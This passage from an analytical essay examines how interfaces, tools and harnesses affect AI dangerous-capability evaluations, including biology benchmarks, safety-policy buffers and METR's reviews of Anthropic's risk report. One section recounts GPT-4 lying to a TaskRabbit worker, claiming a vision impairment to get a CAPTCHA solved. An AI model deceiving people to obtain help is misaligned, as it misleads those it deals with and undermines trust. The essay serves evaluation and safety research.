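| Meta | 101 text-only | gpt-oss-120b | 40.7% |
| Reflection AI | 107 text-only, new version | Beam | 52% |
| Reflection AI | 107 text-only, new version | GLM-5.2 | 56.4% |

Beam's and GPT-5.5's scores of 52% aren't directly comparable, because the two models answered different questions and most of GPT-5.5's came with images. Reflection AI warns readers not to treat its result as a score on the complete test. Meta labels its column "VCT" but explains in the text that it used a subset. Meta also lists a human score of 22.0%, which is so close to the experts' 22.1% on the full test that it may not be a text-only score.

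Leaving out the image questions is still better than marking them wrong. If Reflection AI had marked all 172 wrong, Beam's score would have fallen from 52% to about 20%, slightly below the experts' average on the original test. An evaluator might then have concluded that the model knew no more than a typical virologist, even though it answered text questions far better than one does.

Leaving out questions that depend on images is also the more cautious choice when a developer compares a text-only model with models that accept images. Meta and Reflection AI both judged their models partly by whether they exceeded the capabilities already available from open models. Including the image questions would make a text-only model look weaker by comparison, and so safer to release.

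However, the smaller test has only 101 questions, so Meta's margins of error are 6 to 8 points either way, and Meta can't tell whether its model is better or worse than the experts.

Even a text-only test can understate a model's ability because of its interface. Reflection AI's prompt template showed the answer format with a dollar sign before the word "LETTERS". Some models copied the dollar sign into their answers, and the grading program treated those answers as missing until Reflection AI corrected for it. Meta had a similar problem with badly formatted answers and used another language model to extract the choices. Without these corrections, formatting errors unrelated to biology would have lowered scores on a test of dangerous knowledge.

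### Reading figures from biology papers

FigQA tests figure reading much more directly. It is part of LAB-Bench, a set of 2,457 multiple-choice questions about the practical work of biology research. Rodriques (2024) announced the benchmark for the research organisation FutureHouse in *LAB-Bench*, and reported that every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored near chance on FigQA, while people did well. He attributed the difficulty to small details and to questions that require combining several parts of one figure.

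Scores also depend on how evaluators count unanswered questions. A model can decline any question by choosing "Insufficient information." Inspect Evals' *LAB-Bench*, a public version of the test with 181 FigQA questions, reports accuracy over all questions and precision over only the ones the model answered. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 45 right, its accuracy is 45% and its precision is 75%. A model that declines whenever a figure is blurry can therefore have low accuracy even if it reads most clear figures correctly.

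Scores have risen a lot since 2024. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview scored 79.7% without tools and 89.0% when it could crop the images and run image-processing code. Human experts scored 77.0%. The tools eliminated almost half of the model's errors, but the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from cropping alone.

The test setup can change FigQA scores by a few points. LLM Stats' *FigQA* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 78.3%. When Anthropic retested the model with a different set of tools and an updated grader, it scored 75.1%.

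Anthropic has also measured the effect of a zoom tool by itself, though on charts from outside biology. Anthropic gave models 100 questions about dense, real-world charts, once with the tool and once without:

| Model | Without zoom | With zoom | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 29% | 73% | 44 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13% | 44% | 31 points |

The tool only sends the model an enlarged part of the same chart. The extra requests also gave the models more room to reason, but more reasoning did little for vision on Humanity's First Exam, so most of the gain probably came from seeing the details better. An evaluator who tested Fable 5 without the tool would have missed its ability to answer more than half of the questions it could answer with the tool, and anyone who can write a short program could add such a tool.

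A newer benchmark separates reading a figure from finding it. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) wrote 101 new figure questions for *LABBench2* and asked each one in three ways. The model got the figure as an image, the whole paper as a PDF, or only the question and had to find the paper itself. Scores fell at each step. Laurent and colleagues were impressed by how well the leading models read a figure they were given, but the models had much more trouble when they had to find the paper first.

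The headline score on these questions comes from the hardest version, where the model has to find the paper, so it is a poor measure of vision alone. A model could read every figure perfectly and still score badly because its search tool returned the wrong papers.

Laurent and colleagues found another interface problem in their tests with DNA sequences. GPT-5.2 Pro's score was artificially low when the sequences were provided as files, because OpenAI's API did not accept the required file types for that model. That score therefore does not measure the model's knowledge of biology.

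### What a low figure score says about biology

A model that reads figures badly may still know a lot of biology. LLM Stats lists Grok-4.1 Thinking at only 34.0% on FigQA, while LLM Stats' *Virology Capabilities Test* lists it at 61.0% on VCT, higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the full test. The site describes VCT as a text benchmark, so the 61.0% may come from the text-only questions. If so, the contrast is even clearer, because the model got its high score on questions that didn't require reading a figure.

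SecureBio's test on human pathogens follows the same design as VCT but contains no images. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% on it and Beam 61%. According to SecureBio, a score of 31% is above the median for expert biologists. Three of SecureBio's four knowledge tests are text-only, so poor vision can't be hiding much ability on those.

A user can often get around a model's poor vision by describing the figure in words. LLaVA-1.5 did far better on abstract puzzles when a stronger model described the pictures for it. A low FigQA score is therefore weak evidence that a model couldn't help someone with biology. It mainly shows that the model can't reliably read figures by itself.

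But describing a picture well can require expertise. The virologist who wrote SecureBio's announcement recalls showing colleagues pictures from failed experiments and asking for advice. An experienced researcher could describe such a picture in words, but a beginner might not know which details to mention. Poor vision therefore probably limits a model's usefulness to beginners more than to experts, and many biosecurity researchers worry most about beginners.

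For the same reason, a high score on text-only questions can overstate how much a model would help a beginner. The person who wrote the question has already noticed the important details and described them. In the laboratory, the beginner would have to do that, or the model would have to identify them in a photograph.

This limit is weakening as vision improves. SecureBio's experts showed GPT-5.5 two figures from an unpublished study, and it interpreted both correctly. Two figures are a tiny sample, but the model is unlikely to have seen them in training. A user whose model reads images badly can also ask a different model to describe them, without help from a human expert.

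### GPT-4 gets a person to read a CAPTCHA

An agent may be able to find this kind of help itself. The best-known example comes from tests of GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. OpenAI had asked the evaluation team at the Alignment Research Center, which later became METR, to examine whether the model could gather resources and copy itself without human help. One obstacle was a CAPTCHA that GPT-4 couldn't solve. Websites use these puzzles to keep out bots, usually by asking visitors to read distorted text or pick out objects in pictures.

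According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for small jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The evaluators had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should hide what it was and make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the CAPTCHA.

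The evaluators did much of the work, though the story is often retold as if GPT-4 had acted alone. By their own account, a researcher operated the web browser for the model, and the researchers suggested using TaskRabbit. The model seems to have come up with the excuse itself. The team also concluded that the version of GPT-4 it tested was not effective at copying itself or acquiring resources on its own.

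The test is weak evidence that GPT-4 could have planned and carried out such a scheme in 2023. It is better evidence that the model didn't need to see the picture, because it could get the answer from someone who did. It only had to recognise what it was missing and write a convincing message. An evaluator who gave GPT-4 the CAPTCHA and recorded a failure would have been right about its vision, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that a CAPTCHA would always stop it.

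Agents no longer need a person to read images for them. On desktop tasks, o3 did much better when a small second model supplied the click locations. A second model is cheap, responds in seconds and is unlikely to check whether the request comes from an AI.

Having a person or a second model read images works best when the agent needs only a few facts from a picture. Asking a person about every screen of a Pokémon game would take far too long, and using a second model adds cost and introduces that model's own mistakes. The agent also has to ask at the right time. When Claude Opus 4.5 failed to notice the key it needed in Pokémon, it had no particular reason to ask anyone to look for one.

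### Few safety evaluations test both forms

Developers and evaluators very rarely publish results that compare how a model answers the same dangerous-capability question with an image and with a text description of that image. SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 includes scores for the full VCT and for its text-only questions, but the text-only questions are not text versions of the image questions. Meta and Reflection AI report only text results. LABBench2 has three versions of its figure questions, but all three require the model to read the figure as an image.

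The missing test would be fairly easy to design. An evaluator could ask each of VCT's 221 image questions three times, once with the picture, once with a written description instead, and once with neither. The third condition matters because a model may be able to answer some questions from the question's text alone, and a good score on those doesn't measure its vision.

An expert who knows the question will tend to mention the one detail that answers it, so the describer should see only the picture, as with the abstract puzzles. Testing the model with descriptions by both beginners and experts would also show how much training a user needs to make up for the model's poor vision.

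Writing 221 image descriptions would take much less work than creating the test, which took 68 experts. Until someone writes them, a developer whose model scores low on an image-based biology test can't tell how much the score would rise if a user described each image in a few sentences. Yet some safety policies call for evaluators to bring out a model's full ability.

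## How fast better interfaces raise measured ability, and what safety policies allow for

Evaluators who try to bring out a model's full ability can use only the interfaces that exist when they run the test, and a better one may appear a week later. How much that matters depends on how quickly interfaces improve and how often developers retest their models.

### From a changed setting to a new model

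The improvements in the earlier cases took very different amounts of time to arrive:

| Change | Example | Before | After | Who can make the change, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | GPT-5.6 Sol keeps its reasoning and summaries on ARC-AGI-3 | 13.3% | 38.3% | Any paying customer, in hours |
| New tool | Claude Fable 5 can zoom in on charts | 29% | 73% | Any programmer, in days |
| Helper model | o3 gets help with clicking on desktop tasks | 23.0% | 51.0% | Any programmer, in days once the helper exists |
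| Fine-tuning of one component | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking learns to read boards and then solves mazes from pictures | 13.8% | 67.1% | Anyone with the weights, in days or weeks |
| New model generation | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 on desktop tasks | 62.9% | 86.0% | The developer, in about ten months |

All the times except the last are rough estimates. Safety policies handle a new model generation best, because developers usually test one before they release it. The other changes can happen between tests, and the developer may never learn of them.

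Building a good harness takes some work. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models in its time-horizon study. METR did less for the others, and it treats its published horizons as reasonable lower bounds. But once a harness's code is published, everyone else can get it as quickly as they can download it.

### Gains measured in training compute

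A 25-point gain on one test may reflect a larger or smaller improvement than a 25-point gain on another. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) therefore looked for a common unit to compare gains. They studied "post-training enhancements", which improve a model after its initial training. These include tools, prompts, harnesses, ways of choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning on better data.

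Their unit is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the enhancement:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

Here C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute a model without the enhancement would need to reach the same score.

In one example, a model wrote many solutions to each maths problem, and a second model, the verifier, chose the best. Training the verifier to judge every step, instead of only the final answer, raised the score from 52% to 60%. With the old verifier, a model trained with about 200 times as much compute scored 72%, a gain of 20 points. If every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, the better verifier's 8-point gain is equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times as much training compute.

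Training the new verifier used about 0.001% as much compute as training the original model. It also required people to label 800,000 steps, which would take more than 1,100 hours at five seconds per step.

Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance as much as using over 5 times as much training compute would have, and for some the figure was over 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. Toolformer, a small model trained to use aids such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, maths and dates, although GPT-3's training had taken about 20 times as much compute.

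The individual figures are unreliable. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. For one pair of enhancements, their formula gave a gain of 1.2 million on a maths test, but a figure that large can mean only that extra compute does little for that test.

The unit is also a poor measure of many interface gains. A language model without tools can't browse the web or run code, however much compute went into training it, so Davidson and colleagues consider the measure meaningless for such tasks. Similarly, if a harness misreads a model's click coordinates, a larger model would miss the button too.

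They also found that larger models often benefit more from an enhancement. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped large models more than small ones, and small versions of Toolformer had trouble learning to use the tools. A harness that didn't help an earlier model may therefore help its larger successor.

Later studies have mostly compared scores directly. Starace cites a 2025 forecasting study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of real software problems with little elicitation and 62.2% with more. He also cites a comparison of 33 harnesses on eight benchmarks, in which the models' ranking stayed stable but their scores became harder to predict. A leaderboard can therefore rank models correctly even if its scores are a poor measure of how much each model can do, which is what safety thresholds usually depend on.

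### Some models gain little from a better harness

Starace tested five models on GAIA, a set of questions that require an assistant to browse the web, read files and reason through several steps. He compared three harnesses. In the simplest, the model alternated between reasoning and acting. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, all played by the same model. The third had the model write a complete plan before it could use any tools.

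The table shows the difference between the best and worst harness for four of the models on 86 questions of medium difficulty.

| Model | All runs | Without runs affected by a software fault |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 points | 28 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 points | 22 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 points | 6 points |

The fault stopped some Claude runs, mostly in the two more elaborate harnesses. Counting those runs as wrong answers made the harnesses look more alike than they were.

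GPT-5.5 gained little from a better harness. On 53 easier questions, the gap between the best and worst of its three scores was 4 points. Opus 4.7's gap on these questions also shrank to 3 points without the affected runs. Chance probably accounts for part of even these small gaps, because the best score minus the worst can never be negative.

Starace predicted that harnesses would matter less for more capable models. Results on the medium questions contradict this, since Opus 4.7 gained more than the weaker Sonnet 4.6. Evaluators therefore can't assume that the problem will disappear as models improve.

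The experiment may overstate how much harnesses matter in normal use, because Starace switched off the models' reasoning mode. A harness that makes a model write a plan gives it a chance to reason, which reasoning mode would have provided anyway. The simplest harness also had a different web tool from the other two, so part of the gap may come from the tool.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found even smaller harness effects on tests of bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and flattery. Across six models, two of the three harnesses changed the average score by less than one point. These tests measure how a model behaves rather than how well it plans, so they are only weak evidence about hidden ability.

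The third harness lowered the average by 7.3 points, apparently because it split each question into parts and usually dropped the multiple-choice options before passing the parts on. Changing only the answer format, from multiple choice to open-ended, moved scores by about 5 to 20 points on most of the tests.

Averages can also hide large effects on individual models. On the flattery test, this third harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A small average effect is therefore a poor reason to test a model with only one harness.

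### What a 23-month lag is worth

METR's 2025 comparison found that time horizons on visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. Take a factor of 50. If horizons in both areas double at the same rate, the lag is:

lag = doubling time × log₂(50) ≈ doubling time × 5.6

The lag depends heavily on the doubling time. At four months per doubling, it is about 23 months. METR (2026) reports that horizons grew about sixfold in nine months, which is a doubling every 3.5 months and gives a lag of about 20 months. At METR's original estimate of seven months per doubling, the lag would be more than three years. One of the main researchers behind METR's time-horizon paper also warns that people overstate the precision of these measurements.

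Suppose a model has a horizon of 2 minutes on screen tasks and 100 minutes on software tasks, and a safety policy treats 100 minutes on screen tasks as dangerous. How soon the model reaches that threshold depends on how much of the 50-fold gap comes from the interface. The table shows what happens if someone fixes the interface today and the underlying ability keeps doubling every four months.

| Part of the gap caused by the interface | Horizon today, after the fix | Horizon in six months | Time until 100 minutes |
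|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 minutes | 6 minutes | 23 months |
| A factor of 5 | 10 minutes | 28 minutes | 13 months |
| All of it | 100 minutes | 283 minutes | None |

If planning causes the whole gap, a developer that tests every six months gets plenty of warning. It would measure about 6, 16 and then 45 minutes in successive tests before the model reached the dangerous level. A threefold buffer would cover the progress between two tests.

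If the interface causes the whole gap, one new tool introduced between tests could take the model from 2 minutes to 100 minutes. Only a 50-fold buffer would cover that, which would classify many harmless models as dangerous. Finding out what causes the gap is therefore much more useful than testing slightly more often.

The evidence on computer use suggests that agents are held back by both interface problems and other limits. Help with clicking more than doubled o3's score on desktop tasks, but agents that read web pages as text had horizons about as short as those that used screenshots. Newer agents also forget instructions during long office tasks, which seeing the screen more clearly wouldn't fix. The middle row is probably the most realistic, although the factor of 5 is only an illustration.

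### What safety policies require

OpenAI commits in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework to testing models at their highest settings, with the best harnesses available at the time and in a version that rarely refuses. It treats the result as a lower bound on what users might achieve, and says it will watch for new elicitation methods. A significant new feature can also lead to a new assessment of an existing model.

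Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, also from 2025, uses alert thresholds meant to give a warning before a model reaches a dangerous level. The company's evaluators try to give the model the kinds of harnesses and other aids that people are likely to build around it. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or change the thresholds.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more detailed. Companies that sign it must test their models with elicitation that matches what realistic attackers could manage, and with the harnesses and tools that ordinary users are likely to have. Their safety margins must allow for tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability and for improvements after the assessment. They must generally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, and sooner if new tools, more computing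 power at run time or further training materially change what a model can do.

The EU code therefore explicitly covers tools released later, and OpenAI covers them in more general terms. Perception gets much less attention. The code lists image processing and computer use among the capabilities that can contribute to risk, but none of the three 2025 texts requires evaluators to check whether a model could read the test it failed.

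A company may also not know about new tools that other people build, such as a zoom tool for a model with downloadable weights.

Anthropic has changed its approach more than once. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* let it release a model with existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the danger thresholds. The main sections of version 3.4 (2026), which took effect in July, cover industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, governance, and Risk Reports and their outside review. Anthropic had published version 3.2 only ten weeks earlier, so the other companies' 2025 rules may also soon be out of date.

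*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for abandoning, in version 3, its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. With fewer fixed commitments, more depends on the company's judgement, and therefore on the quality of its evidence about capability.

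The three 2025 texts set no number for the buffer, but Anthropic's 2023 policy gives an idea of what one can look like. According to Davidson and colleagues, a model passed a task if it succeeded just 10% of the time, and reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks.

A 10% bar would catch a lot of hidden ability, but not all of it. Claude Opus 4.7 would have cleared it on mazes, where it scored 31% when working from pictures. On desktop tasks with a limit of 15 steps, o3 would have just missed it with 9.1% by itself, even though it scored 42.4% with a helper model for clicking. The comparison is loose because these scores are averages over many tasks, while Anthropic applied its bar to each task separately.

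### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody intended. Its first claim is that the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. One limitation Anthropic lists is that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes.

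In an October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

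A better harness can undermine this kind of reassurance. If a model is harmless only because it loses track of long plans, improving its memory could make it dangerous without any retraining. A model that reliably refuses to do harm may well keep refusing after the same change.

METR's review would not have caught an ability that Anthropic's tests had missed, because it relied on the same incomplete evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, although it removed nothing.

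Poor vision is probably a small part of the problem here, because an agent working inside an AI company mostly handles code and other text. Memory, tools and token limits matter more. On ARC-AGI-3, a different memory setting raised GPT-6 Astra's score at low reasoning effort from 17.5% to 98.0%. It is therefore safest to test a model with a harness at least as good as the one the company's staff use.

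Some failures look more like weaknesses in a model's judgement than in its interface. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in Anthropic's report, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on a separate research task it chose poor measures of success.

In those tests, Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before, and METR said it would need more hard tasks to set an upper limit on the model's ability. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on a small amount of information from Anthropic.

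METR later had much more access, and in November its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. This shows that two informed groups can disagree about whether the same models have crossed a threshold, though it doesn't mean that a poor interface had hidden the ability.

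### What better tests would cost

Paired tests take the least work when a program generates the tasks. The code that draws a maze can also print it as text, so the main extra step is running the model a second time. A fair text version of a desktop task takes much more work, because the evaluator has to supply suitable commands and often rewrite the grading. Just repairing the existing version of OSWorld took about ten people two months.

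Evaluators can read logs of tests they have already run, which Kirgis and colleagues say costs far less than running more tests. They cite studies in which tool-use errors accounted for at least half of the failed tasks. They also examined τ-Bench Airline, a customer service test for agents, and concluded that faulty and ambiguous tasks had led to an underestimate of nearly 50% on its strictest measure, which requires success on all five attempts.

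Researchers can find interface failures in a log only if it contains exactly what the model received. That input can be hard to reconstruct, because the benchmark, the harness and the model's provider may each add instructions. Kirgis and colleagues also recommend deciding in advance what the analysis is for. A few clear examples can prove that a failure happens, but estimating how often takes a much larger and more carefully chosen sample.

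The written reasoning in a model's logs is an unreliable guide to what went wrong, and logs can't show what the agent would have done if it hadn't got stuck. To find out, evaluators have to fix the fault and run the task again.

Testing a model with two harnesses costs roughly twice as much as testing it with one. ARC Prize spent about $43,000 in total to test GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort under both conditions. That is little compared with the cost of developing such a model, but a lot for a small research group. A cheaper option is to rerun only a random sample of the failed tasks with the second harness. If many of these tasks now succeed, the full comparison is worth paying for. A few may succeed by luck on a second attempt, so the evaluator should also rerun the same tasks with the first harness.

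Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that prompts and tools don't, but outsiders can rarely do it on closed models, and its results are harder to interpret. Training only the vision component of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking helped it solve mazes but made it worse at understanding images in general. Training a model on the dangerous task itself may teach it a new ability instead of revealing one it already had. But if attackers can download the weights, they can do the same training, so the evaluator should count the result whether or not the ability is new.

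Developers can also watch for improvements after release. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a company may need a smaller buffer if it monitors how customers use its model and can block dangerous uses. This works only while the company controls access, so a model with downloadable weights needs a larger buffer before release.

### When generous aids overstate the danger

Too much help causes the opposite error. In the maze tests, a program that recorded every dead end did part of the planning for the model. In Pokémon, a guidebook supplied the route. An evaluator who counted those results as the model's own planning would have overestimated its planning ability.

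High scores can also overstate practical ability. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study in which software maintainers would have rejected half of the solutions that passed a well-known coding test. Some aids are also expensive. Davidson and colleagues estimate that one harness multiplied a model's running costs by about 80, and that choosing the best of 100 answers multiplied them by 200. An attacker might pay that much for one break-in, but probably not for each of a million scam messages.

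False alarms can also do harm by leading a developer to delay a useful model or block legitimate questions from biologists. If tests with unrealistic aids keep raising false alarms, staff may start to discount real ones.

How much help the model should get depends on what the evaluator wants to know. To predict how a product will behave, the evaluator should use the product's own harness. To argue that nobody could do serious harm with the model, the evaluator should include any aid a capable attacker could realistically get, even one that does some of the planning. The evaluator should then report the result as that of the model and its aids together.

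The safety buffer also has to cover aids that nobody has built yet, which are harder to allow for. Developers could estimate how large it should be by retesting last year's models with current harnesses. If an old model's success rate on a dangerous task rises from 10% to 30%, the original test underestimated it by at least 20 percentage points, and a new test could underestimate a new model by a similar amount. Davidson and colleagues made a similar proposal in 2023, suggesting that developers track how the gains from the best enhancements grow over time and use the results to design safety buffers.
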